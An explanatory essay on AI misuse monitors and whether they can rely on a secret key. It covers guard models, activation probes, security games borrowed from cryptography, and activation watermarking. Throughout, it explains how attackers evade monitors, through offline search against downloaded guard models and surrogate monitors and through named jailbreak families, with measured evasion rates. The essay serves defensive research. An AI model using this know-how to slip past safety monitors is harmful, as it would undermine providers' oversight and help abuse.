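# Can AI misuse monitors safely rest their security on a secret key?

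## What misuse monitors do, and why a public design is a weakness

A misuse monitor reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags use that breaks the provider's policy. Companies that sell access to large language models run monitors alongside the models, mostly to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Providers can also use monitors to detect more ordinary misuse, such as spam.

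Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they still need monitors because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes the monitors Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, gives this reason for adding them. Misuse has already occurred. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that came to light in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations.

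### What a monitor reads, and what follows a flag

The simplest monitors read text. A guard model is a separate language model that takes a policy and a conversation from the provider and labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, as examples. This approach is flexible, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost.

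Reading the model's activations takes far less computation. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that uses them to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe.

Large providers combine the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's pipeline. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, where a more compute-intensive text classifier and a probe score it together. The first stage never refuses a request itself, so its false alarms do little damage. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Google DeepMind's researchers tested a similar cascade, which uses the probe's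 verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. The company now runs probes in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that needs no separate classifier. After each response, Anthropic appends a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Zhang and colleagues report that, on Claude Fable 5, this monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

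After a flag, the provider can block the response, sometimes partway through, since a probe can score each token (a word or a fragment of one) as the model produces it. The provider can also queue the conversation for human review, which is why each of Claude's self-assessments includes a priority score, or close the account. Staff can also review attacks that succeeded and retrain the monitor on them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate items. The distinction matters a good deal when a user is running experiments, because the user learns from a block that a safeguard was triggered but learns nothing when the conversation is quietly queued for review.

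### Thresholds and false alarms

Most monitors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold the provider picks. A lower threshold catches more harmful use but also interrupts more innocent people. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless uses that the monitor flags. The evasion rate is the share of harmful responses that it fails to flag. The evasion rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero.

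Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) provide realistic figures in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a Reflection AI model with around 500 billion parameters, and tested it on 6,282 recorded sessions of an AI agent carrying out tasks. At a strict threshold, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones. At a looser threshold, it caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%.

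Suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. This proportion is invented, but misuse is rare. The strict threshold catches 80 of the 100 and raises 979 false alarms, while the loose threshold catches 94 and raises 5,435. Catching the 14 extra harmful sessions therefore adds about 4,450 false alarms. Even at the strict threshold, about 12 in 13 flags are wrong.

This arithmetic is why providers care so much about false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. For harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked, they counted a false alarm as less than half as bad as a miss. Researchers also compare monitors by how much harm they catch at a fixed false-positive rate, because a provider has the staff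 and goodwill to interrupt or review very few innocent users, as Pramod and colleagues point out.

Finding the harmful part of a long session is harder than detecting that the session contains harm. Alfano and colleagues therefore also divided each session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. At the loose setting, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. At the strict setting, the probe caught 65.0%. These are strong results for such a small classifier, but text monitors are still useful because the language models did better than the probe on short, isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

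The same researchers replayed attacks from an automated red-teaming agent, a program that hunts for jailbreaks. With the probe in place, the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent got no feedback from the probe while devising those attacks, so the figure measures how well the probe catches attackers who are not trying to evade it.

### Searching offline

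An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the monitor to choose requests. The most useful source of that knowledge is a working copy of the monitor, and guard models can often be downloaded for free. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes what an attacker can do with a copy.

Suppose a provider runs a public guard model over a public language model. An attacker can download both and start with a harmful request that the guard model would normally catch. A program rewrites the request in many ways, feeds each version to the local language model, and passes the response to the local guard model. A version scores 1 if the response is harmful and the guard model doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the versions that scored 1, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. An attacker who wants to do less work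 can skip the rewriting, try the request in a list of known jailbreak templates, and keep whichever ones work. In both cases, the attacker sends nothing to the real service until the end.

An attacker with a copy of the monitor can test prompts on their own machine, where the provider can't see the failed attempts. Otherwise, they would have to experiment on the live service, where each failure might be flagged and enough flags might lead to a ban. The provider of the copied monitor receives only a handful of prompts, all of which its monitor classifies as harmless. Nobody reviews them, so the provider doesn't learn that the monitor has a flaw to fix.

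A guard model of this kind is deterministic, meaning that the same text always gets the same label, so a response that evades the attacker's copy also evades the provider's monitor. It will also evade the monitor of any other company that runs the same guard model. When Aremu and colleagues ran searches of this sort against three monitors without secret keys, the attacks evaded each of them at least 79% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate.

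The problem is somewhat limited because the attacker needs a stand-in for the language model as well as for the monitor. It is clearest when a provider serves an open model such as Qwen or Kimi, which the attacker can also run. If the language model is private, an attacker can still copy a public guard model but has to guess the responses it will read. A probe on a private model is even harder to copy, because outsiders cannot compute the activations. If the language model is public, though, keeping the probe private may not help much. Aremu and colleagues point out that outsiders can often independently find the activation patterns that such monitors rely on.

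### Kerckhoffs's principle and three kinds of secret

Cryptographers met a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher. The one now known as Kerckhoffs's principle is that the system should not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". The full version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) links Shannon's maxim to all modern research on provable security.

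The key still has to be secret, or the enemy could read the messages too. It is a short random value that the users choose and the enemy has to guess. A key is easier to keep secret than a design because very few people need to have it, and if it leaks, they can pick another. Many people have to know a design to build and repair it, so it will probably leak, and then somebody has to invent a new one.

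People who talk about keeping a monitor secret may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

A provider can hide its monitor's design, including whether it uses guard models or probes, how it trained them, and what happens after a flag. But the large companies have voluntarily published much of this information. The papers on the Gemini probes and on Anthropic's classifiers describe architectures and training methods in some detail.

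A provider can publish a monitor's design but hide its trained weights, the numbers that determine its decisions. This is much like keeping a secret key, because an outsider without the weights cannot compute exactly what the monitor will flag. But the weights are not random, as training pushes them towards whatever separates harmful from harmless text. An attacker who follows the same recipe on similar data therefore gets an approximate copy of the monitor, and attacks that beat the copy may well beat the original.

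A provider can instead hide only a key, the random seed that determines the monitor in use. The design and training recipe are public, and attackers can build as many sample monitors as they like with their own keys. Activation watermarking, proposed by Aremu and colleagues, is a method of this type. This approach assumes that monitors with different keys miss different requests. If they all miss the same ones, an attacker can find those requests using a monitor with any key, and keeping the real key secret adds no protection.

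### How much openness?

"Security by obscurity" is a dismissive term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, argue that AI developers should learn from the security field's long and bad experience with it. They write about AI transparency in general, but their argument applies to monitors too.

Critics of relying on obscurity have two main complaints. It is risky and creates a false sense of security, and it makes systems worse over time because outsiders who cannot examine a system cannot report its flaws. Security researchers now routinely publish attacks after allowing time for repairs, reasoning that the flaw existed whether or not anyone wrote about it. Hall and colleagues also want designers to state which threats a system does not protect against. This would be an improvement for monitors, because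 outsiders cannot check the claim "our monitor is robust", but researchers can try to refute the claim "our monitor misses at most this share of harmful responses, against an attacker who knows everything except the key".

Still, there is a case for keeping some details private. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to work out what it is. They reject obscurity as the main protection, not as one measure among several. Combining several protections is an old idea in security, called defence in depth, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI agents.

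The case for hiding a design is arguably stronger for monitors than it ever was for ciphers. An attacker who knows little about a monitor has to experiment on the live service, where the provider can see the attempts in its logs, whereas an intercepted message can be attacked at home for years without anyone noticing. Cryptographers can also publish their best ciphers because those ciphers hold up under public attack. No misuse monitor has a comparable record, and Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Publishing a monitor's design therefore shows attackers how a system known to be breakable works, and it leads to repairs only if people study the design and the provider acts on what they find.

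No one can say how much protection the hidden details provide. Outsiders cannot test it, and the provider may not notice when an attacker has learned the details from a former employee, a published paper or a lucky guess. A provider loses little by keeping its exact thresholds and training data secret, but it should choose its monitor as if the attacker already had them.

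## What it means for a monitor to be secure when only the key is secret

A provider that assumes attackers know its monitor's design must state precisely what they still can't do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a defence needs a stated threat model that sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim that the defence is secure is either unfalsifiable or could be contradicted by almost any experiment.

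Cryptographers usually define security using a hypothetical game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that a challenger runs the system honestly while an adversary tries to break it. The rules specify what the adversary may see and what counts as winning. The system is secure if every adversary the rules allow would have a small enough probability of winning.

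### The game

Aremu and colleagues describe the attacker's goal and knowledge in terms that translate directly into a game:

1. The provider publishes a family of monitors, one for each possible key, and the rule for drawing keys. It also states which responses break its policy and what false-positive rate it will accept, say 1%.
2. The provider draws a key k at random and builds the monitor with that key, D_k. It sets the threshold so that D_k flags at most 1% of harmless traffic.
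3. The attacker learns everything except k. They pick keys of their own, build surrogates, and search against those for as long as they like.
4. The attacker sends requests to the real service. The language model answers, and the attacker never finds out whether D_k flagged the exchange.
5. The game ends at the first harmful response. The attacker wins if D_k misses it and loses if D_k flags it.

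Aremu and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited computing power and unlimited requests to the language model. They count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker consulted some monitor from the family while preparing it. Rewording a request after a refusal doesn't make an attack adaptive, because the refusal comes from the language model and carries no information about the monitor.

To write the evasion rate as a formula, let D_k(π, x) be 1 if the monitor flags response x to prompt π, and 0 if it doesn't. Let H be the set of harmful responses. Then the evasion rate is

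ε = Pr[ D_k(π, x) = 0 | x ∈ H ]

or, in words, the probability that the monitor stays silent given that the response is harmful.

The evasion rate counts only the prompts that get a harmful response from the model. Suppose that, over many plays of the game, attackers send 1,000 prompts. The model refuses 800 of them and gives harmful responses to the other 200, and the monitor misses 60 of those. The evasion rate is 30%, although only 6% of all the prompts got a harmful response that the monitor missed. Leaving out the refusals stops a provider from crediting its monitor for them.

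The probability is also averaged over the random choice of key. A provider uses one key at a time, so a low average is less reassuring if a few keys are much weaker than the rest.

In the same game, a monitor without a key is a family with only one member. Every surrogate is an exact copy of that monitor, so ε is 1 once the attacker's search succeeds.

Step 3 reveals the design, as Kerckhoffs advised. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) give an economic argument for revealing a design on purpose. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and some report the flaws they find while others exploit them. Exploiting a flaw usually pays better, so when an owner makes a system costly to examine, the well-meaning hackers tend to give up first. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its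 flaw found first by someone who will exploit it. The proof requires that some well-meaning hackers can examine the open system at no cost. That may not hold for monitors, since testing one takes a large model, computing time and a supply of harmful requests.

### What the attacker can see

The rules above describe no-box access. Two changes to them give the other levels.

| Access | What the attacker has besides the design | How they search |
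|---|---|---|
| No-box | Nothing from the deployed monitor | Against surrogates with other keys, hoping that the result transfers |
| Black-box | The deployed monitor's decisions on requests they choose | Against the deployed monitor itself, where the provider can log each failure |
| White-box | The key | Offline, against an exact copy |

An evasion rate means little unless we know what access the attacker had. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define a security game for AI systems in which the adversary may be allowed to see the trained model, query it, or tamper with its training data or context. Any claim of security has to specify which of these are allowed. Aremu and colleagues claim robustness only for the no-box game and do not address attackers who can query the monitor or who know its key.

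In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) use the term "partial awareness" for knowing a defence but not the parameters of the copy in use. It ranks below full awareness and above having only a list of defences the target might be using. They gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers and found none that used any information about the defence, so attack research in that field had hardly tested the situation a keyed monitor is meant for.

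An attacker's level of access depends on how the monitor is used, not just on what the provider declares. A monitor that blocks responses gives attackers black-box access for as long as their accounts last. One that only queues conversations for human review keeps them much closer to the no-box game, at least until the provider bans them.

As Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. A monitor that withstood white-box attackers would not need a key, so the key is meant to protect monitors that would fail if attackers had a perfect copy.

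### The comparison with message authentication codes

Cryptographers have a well-studied definition for a check that depends on a secret key. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a method for computing a short tag from a message and a key. Rosulek's textbook chapter *Message Authentication Codes* gives the example of a website that records which account is logged in by storing a small file, called a cookie, in the user's browser. The user could edit the cookie to name somebody else's account. To prevent this, the site adds a tag to the cookie. When the cookie comes back, the site recomputes the tag with its key and rejects the cookie if the two tags don't match.

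Bellare and Rogaway's chapter *Message Authentication* defines the corresponding game. The challenger draws a key. The attacker may ask for the correct tag on any message, and may submit pairs of messages and tags to learn whether the check accepts them. The attacker wins by producing a forgery, which is an accepted tag on a message they never asked the challenger to tag.

The standard definition of security, as given in lecture slides from the University of Oxford, is that every efficient attacker has at most a negl(n) probability of producing a forgery. The security parameter n is in practice the length of the key, and negl is a negligible function, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

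Rosulek notes that an attacker with q guesses at a random value of λ bits succeeds with probability at most q/2^λ. Against a 128-bit tag, 2⁵⁰ guesses (about a quadrillion) succeed with probability 2⁻⁷⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁴. Each extra bit in the tag halves that chance. Bellare and Rogaway prove that some MACs are almost as hard to forge as a random value is to guess. They build the MAC from a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The chance of forgery is at most the chance of guessing the tag plus the attacker's chance of telling the function's outputs from random ones.

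Keyed monitors have nothing like this. Doubling the key length vastly increases the number of monitors in the family, but ε depends on how much the monitors differ in what they miss, and a longer key doesn't make them differ more.

The attacker in the MAC game also gets far more help, with black-box access from the start and the ability to choose which messages to see tagged. Bellare and Rogaway consider a weaker "no-message attack", where the attacker has seen no tagged messages, but they say it often understates what realistic attackers can do. The no-box game for monitors resembles this weaker version. This is partly justified, because a provider can keep quiet about what its monitor flags, whereas a website reveals whether a cookie is valid by accepting or rejecting it.

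How many attempts to allow depends on what happens after a failure. Bellare and Rogaway point out that if a receiver cuts the connection at the first bad tag, it is enough to consider a single attempt. If the receiver ignores bad tags, the attacker can keep trying. Similarly, ending the monitor game at the first harmful response suits a provider that reacts to every flag, but it overstates the security of a provider that takes weeks to review them.

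The games also differ in how the winner is decided. In the MAC game, the challenger recomputes the tag. In the monitor game, someone has to decide whether a response was harmful, which is the problem the monitor is supposed to solve. Villa and colleagues observe that any program that could settle this question would itself be a filter. Aremu and colleagues used a GPT model and a guard model to label responses, and they acknowledge that their figures may reflect those models' blind spots.

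Monitors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so Villa and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the attacker's success rate minus the system's ordinary error rate. If a monitor misses 20% of ordinary harmful responses and 30% of an adaptive attacker's, the advantage is 10 percentage points. This measures how much the attack adds, but it would be a bad way to choose a monitor, because a monitor that never flags anything gives the attacker an advantage of zero even though it misses every harmful response.

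The MAC proof covers every efficient attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as the underlying function is sound. But an experiment on a monitor covers only the attacks the researchers ran. Someone may later find a better attack, so a measured evasion rate is best read as a lower limit on what attackers can achieve.

No known misuse monitor comes close to a negligible evasion rate, and it isn't obvious that all of them need one. An evasion rate of 10% would be unacceptable for a MAC, because an attacker could forge a cookie after a few attempts, with no penalty for the failed ones. For a monitor, it means an attacker gets caught nine times out of ten and may lose their account. This could make spamming unprofitable, but it is much less reassuring against someone who needs just one answer about a biological weapon. A provider should therefore state the evasion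 rate it will tolerate for each kind of misuse.

### Conditions on the secret

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but they want the defender to justify it. They give two conditions a secret should generally meet.

A secret must be easily replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be non-extractable, so that an attacker who queries the system can't learn anything about it. One example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output. Suppose an attacker's own copy of the classifier outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for some image, and the service returns 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker can subtract one from the other to find the secret, 0.2 and −0.2, after a single query.

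The monitor game implies a further condition, independence between keys. An attack that works under one key must fail under another key drawn independently.

For any harmful response, let m be the share of keys whose monitors would miss it. A no-box attacker knows how the provider draws keys but not which key it drew, so the best they can do is find a response with the highest possible m. Their evasion rate is then m. Surrogates help because they let the attacker estimate m.

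Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful responses, 900 are each missed by 10% of keys and the other 100 are each missed by 90% of keys. An attacker who picks a response at random evades the monitor 18% of the time. If the attacker first tests all 1,000 on one surrogate and keeps the ones the surrogate misses, on average 90 of the 900 and 90 of the 100 remain. Half of the remaining responses are now ones that most keys miss, so a random pick from them evades the monitor 50% of the time. If the attacker keeps only responses that evade four surrogates with different keys, about 66 remain, nearly all of them from the 100, and the evasion rate is about 90%.

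If each response had instead been missed by 18% of keys, the surrogates would have been useless and the evasion rate would have stayed at 18%. Independence therefore requires m to be low for every harmful response the attacker can get out of the model, not just on average.

Independence makes non-extractability harder to achieve when the attacker has black-box access. If monitors with different keys treat a request differently, seeing what the real monitor does with that request rules out some of the keys. Any monitor whose decisions depend on its key therefore reveals something about that key. A MAC's tags also carry information about its key, but recovering the key from them would be computationally infeasible. A keyed monitor that discloses its decisions would need a similar argument to show that attackers can't recover its key.

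### Three imagined monitors

As a first example, suppose a guard model scores responses from 0 to 1 and flags anything above roughly 0.5. Its key is a random 256-bit number that moves the threshold up or down by at most 0.01. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so nobody will guess the right one, and the provider can replace it in a second. But an attacker with any copy of the guard model can look for a harmful response that scores below 0.49. That response will pass under every key, so m is 1. The key provides almost no protection, even though it is secret, long and easy to replace.

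MACs can fail in the same way. Bellare and Rogaway stress that an attacker may be able to forge a tag without recovering the key. In their example, a badly designed MAC splits a message into blocks, applies a keyed function to each block, and combines the results with exclusive or, which cancels out identical values. If the message is the same block twice, the tag is all zeros whatever the key is. An attacker who sends such a message with an all-zero tag always succeeds on the first attempt, and a longer key wouldn't help.

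Magika is a Google classifier that identifies file types so that Gmail can send attachments to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker who had the exact model could fool it 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. They then retrained the model from a different random seed, which serves here as a key. Attacks prepared on a model trained from one seed still fooled a model trained from a different seed 35% of the time. Attackers who trained more models and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the success rate of attackers who had the exact model. The new seed gave the model different weights, but training on similar data led it to make many of the same mistakes.

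A monitor could have 1,000 small probes, pick 20 at random for each request, average their scores and then discard the selection. It would have no stored secret to steal or replace, and earlier decisions would reveal nothing about the next selection. Carlini and colleagues consider such fresh randomness an acceptable secret, provided that the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) likewise defines white-box access as knowing everything about the classifier and its defence except the random choices made at test time. An attacker who stole the whole system therefore still wouldn't know which probes would check their next request.

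Using fresh randomness instead of a stored key moves the random draw in the game from step 2 to step 4, which changes what an evasion rate means. With a stored key, an m of 10% means that the monitor misses the response under one key in ten, and a provider that drew such a key will miss it every time. With fresh randomness, every provider misses that response about one time in ten, and an attacker who sends the request again gets another draw.

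But fresh randomness doesn't guarantee independence. If most selections of 20 probes miss the same responses, the attacker can find those responses offline. Athalye and colleagues did this to randomised image classifiers by searching for changes to the image that worked on average over many random draws. Using this and two other techniques, they completely broke six of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and partially broke a seventh.

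Finally, a monitor's key might shape the language model from the start of training, so that changing the key means training the model again. If its keys were perfectly independent and its behaviour revealed nothing about them, this monitor would do extremely well in the no-box game. But if an employee leaked the key, attackers would have white-box access until the provider had a new model ready, which could take months. Generating a new key is trivial, since it is only another random number, but installing it is slow. For monitors, the replaceability condition therefore has to cover installing the new key as well as generating it.

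The guard model with the adjustable threshold has the opposite problem. A new key helps only if it stops attacks that worked under the old one, and here the attacker's collection of harmful responses would keep working even if the provider changed the key every minute.

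## Activation watermarking, a monitor built on a secret key

Probes work because harmful and harmless text already produce different activations in a language model. If the model is public, outsiders can look for the same difference and build much the same probe. In activation watermarking, which Aremu and colleagues propose, the provider instead picks a direction at random, then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) until its activations point in that direction whenever a response breaks the policy. Because the direction is random, outsiders can't find it by studying harmful text.

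A watermark is usually a hidden signal in a text or image that someone with the key can detect. Activation watermarking puts the signal in the model's activations, which stay on the provider's computers, and users see only ordinary text.

### A random direction as the key

Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of 3,584 numbers. You can picture this list as an arrow with a length and a direction in a space with 3,584 dimensions.

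To generate a key, the provider feeds a secret seed into a random number generator and draws 3,584 numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers are the coordinates of an arrow, w, which is equally likely to point in any direction. The key k is technically the seed, but an attacker who learned w wouldn't need the seed.

The provider can use a separate arrow for each of several layers and add up the scores, but Aremu and colleagues tested only one layer at a time. Of layers 6, 14 and 23, layer 23 worked best. They suggest that deeper layers represent more of a text's meaning, which makes it easier to tie the signal to harmful content.

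The monitor compares activations with the key using cosine similarity. If hₜ is the activation for token t, then

cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖w‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows means that only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

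### Training the model to follow the key

Before training, the key has no connection with harm. The provider creates that connection by freezing one copy of the base model and fine-tuning another on responses already labelled harmful or harmless. In the experiments, these responses came from BeaverTails, a public dataset.

Harmful responses often begin with harmless text, so a guard model marks the first unsafe token in each one, and training uses only the tokens from that point on. For harmless responses, training uses every token. Each token also gets a weight rₜ, which rises linearly from 0 to 1, because later tokens in a harmful response tend to be more explicit. In tests, this weighting worked better than equal weights.

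Training then adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

- for a harmful response, L = Σ (KLₜ − λ rₜ cₜ)
- for a harmless response, L = Σ (KLₜ + λ rₜ cₜ)

The sums run over the tokens used in training. The cosine term, λ rₜ cₜ, creates the signal. It has a minus sign in the first line and a plus sign in the second, so the loss falls as harmful activations turn towards w and harmless ones turn towards −w.

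If that were the whole loss, training might wreck the model, since the cosine term takes no account of whether the model still writes sensible text. The KL term is there to prevent this. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each token, it compares the frozen copy's predictions p₀ with the fine-tuned copy's predictions p:

KLₜ = Σᵥ p₀(v) ln( p₀(v) / p(v) )

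This sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose the frozen copy gives two possible next tokens a 50% chance each. If the fine-tuned copy gives the same chances, the divergence is 0. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02, and at 90% and 10% it is 0.51.

The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Aremu and colleagues got their best results with λ = 5. At the last token of a harmful response, where rₜ is 1, raising the cosine by 0.1 then lowers the loss by 0.5. That almost offsets the penalty for the change from 50–50 to 90–10, so training pushes the model strongly to produce the signal. But the model can often do so without changing its predictions much, because an activation has thousands of dimensions and the layers after the 23rd can presumably learn to compensate for a shift in one of them.

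The researchers trained 72 versions of the model with different layers, learning rates, values of λ and token weightings. As they expected, a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes at each training step, moved the model's predictions further from the original model's and lowered its test scores. They therefore chose the lowest of the three rates they tried.

The provider needs both the key and a modified language model, because the original model doesn't produce the signal. A new key requires new fine-tuning, and the modified weights carry traces of the key.

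### Scoring a response and setting the threshold

The monitor computes the cosine for every token in a response and takes a weighted average. In a response of n tokens, the first has weight 1/n, the second 2/n, and so on up to 1. In training, the provider skipped the harmless beginning, but it can't do so with a new response because nobody has marked where the harm starts.

Suppose a response has four tokens with cosines of −0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Their weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the score is

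T = (−0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.8) / 2.5 = 0.5

A plain average would have been 0.325. If the threshold were 0.4, the monitor would flag this response only because of the weights.

Averaging reduces noise from individual tokens, but it can also hide harm. Aremu and colleagues found that the monitor sometimes missed harmful content when it was indirect, for instance when the response presented it as a story, or when it took up only a small part of a long, otherwise harmless response.

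To set the threshold, the provider scores harmless responses that it didn't use for training. With 1,000 such responses and a target false-positive rate of 1%, it places the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Each key needs its own threshold because fine-tuning towards a different direction produces a model with a different spread of scores. The researchers set each threshold before running any attacks and didn't change it afterwards.

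### An example in two dimensions

Now suppose that an activation had just two numbers and that the provider drew the key w = (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning might then change the activations for one harmful and one harmless token like this:

| Token | Activation | Cosine with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before fine-tuning | (3, −1) | 0.32 |
| Harmless, before fine-tuning | (2, 2) | 0.99 |
| Harmful, after fine-tuning | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
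| Harmless, after fine-tuning | (−2, −1) | −0.89 |

Before fine-tuning, the harmless token happens to score higher. Afterwards, any threshold between −0.89 and 0.95 separates the two.

An attacker who knows the method but not the key might draw the direction (0.8, −0.6) as their own key and fine-tune a surrogate model with it. In that model, the harmful token might have the activation (3, −1). The attacker can measure its cosine with their own key, which is 0.95, but can't measure its cosine with the provider's key, which is only 0.32.

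Two dimensions would be far too few in practice. Eighteen directions spaced 20° apart cover the whole circle, so one of them would always lie within 10° of the provider's key. The attacker could train a surrogate for each direction and be sure that one was nearly right.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

This trick stops working with thousands of dimensions. Two random vectors in high dimensions are "almost always almost orthogonal" (perpendicular), according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

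We can scale both arrows to length 1 and rotate the space until the first arrow is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), because neither step changes the angle between them. The cosine between the arrows is then the first number in the second arrow. That arrow has d numbers, one for each dimension, and their squares add up to 1. No dimension is special, so each square is 1/d on average, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. This is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.58 in three, but only 0.017 in 3,584, which puts the typical angle about 1° away from perpendicular.

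*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions the exponent is 0, so every angle is equally likely. In 3,584 dimensions the exponent is 3,582, and since the sine of 80° is about 0.985, an angle of 80° is about 10⁻²⁴ times as likely as one of 90°. About 2% of random pairs of directions are within 2° of perpendicular in two dimensions, 3% in three dimensions and 96% in 3,584.

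An attacker's random key will therefore almost certainly be close to perpendicular to the provider's. Drawing more keys hardly helps, because nearly all of them will be close to perpendicular too.

The two monitors may miss some of the same responses, even though their keys differ. The attacker carries over a prompt, not an activation, from the surrogate to the real service. Both models learned what counts as harmful from the same kind of labelled examples. If neither learned to recognise some unusual kind of harm, neither will turn its activations towards its own key, and neither monitor will flag the response. Aremu and colleagues describe their method as distilling a text monitor into the model's activations. A new key changes the direction of the signal but doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. Experiments are needed to measure how often both monitors miss the same response.

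### Attacks that ignore the monitor

The experiments used four types of jailbreak, all built from the unsafe questions in XSTest, a public set of test prompts. Jailbroken disguises a request with encodings or unusual spelling. DeepInception puts it inside a fictional story. Multilingual translates it from English into nine other languages. AutoDAN is an automated search that repeatedly improves the text in front of the request.

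Aremu and colleagues compared activation watermarking with three monitors that have no key. Two were 8-billion-parameter guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The third, ActProbe, was a probe trained on the same data and layer as the watermark.

The attacks in the first round were not designed to evade the monitor. AutoDAN, for example, searched only for prompts that the language model would answer. The table gives the evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

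| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | ActProbe | Activation watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

Activation watermarking had the lowest evasion rate on three of the four attacks, by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the probe did better on Jailbroken. This result is respectable compared with other monitors of similar size but poor in absolute terms, because the watermark missed between a third and two thirds of harmful responses even though nobody was trying to evade it.

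The monitor looks much better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The watermark scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on the four attacks. Llama Guard 3 fell as low as 0.41 on AutoDAN, so it usually ranked the harmful response below the harmless one. But a provider that can tolerate only 1% false alarms must set its threshold above nearly every harmless score, and many harmful responses score below that threshold too. On AutoDAN, the watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 but an evasion rate of 68%.

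The researchers chose ActProbe to isolate the effect of the key, but the comparison only partly does so because activation watermarking also changes the language model and ActProbe doesn't. Adding a watermark with a published direction to the comparison would have shown how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the model to separate harmful from harmless activations, which would help even without a secret.

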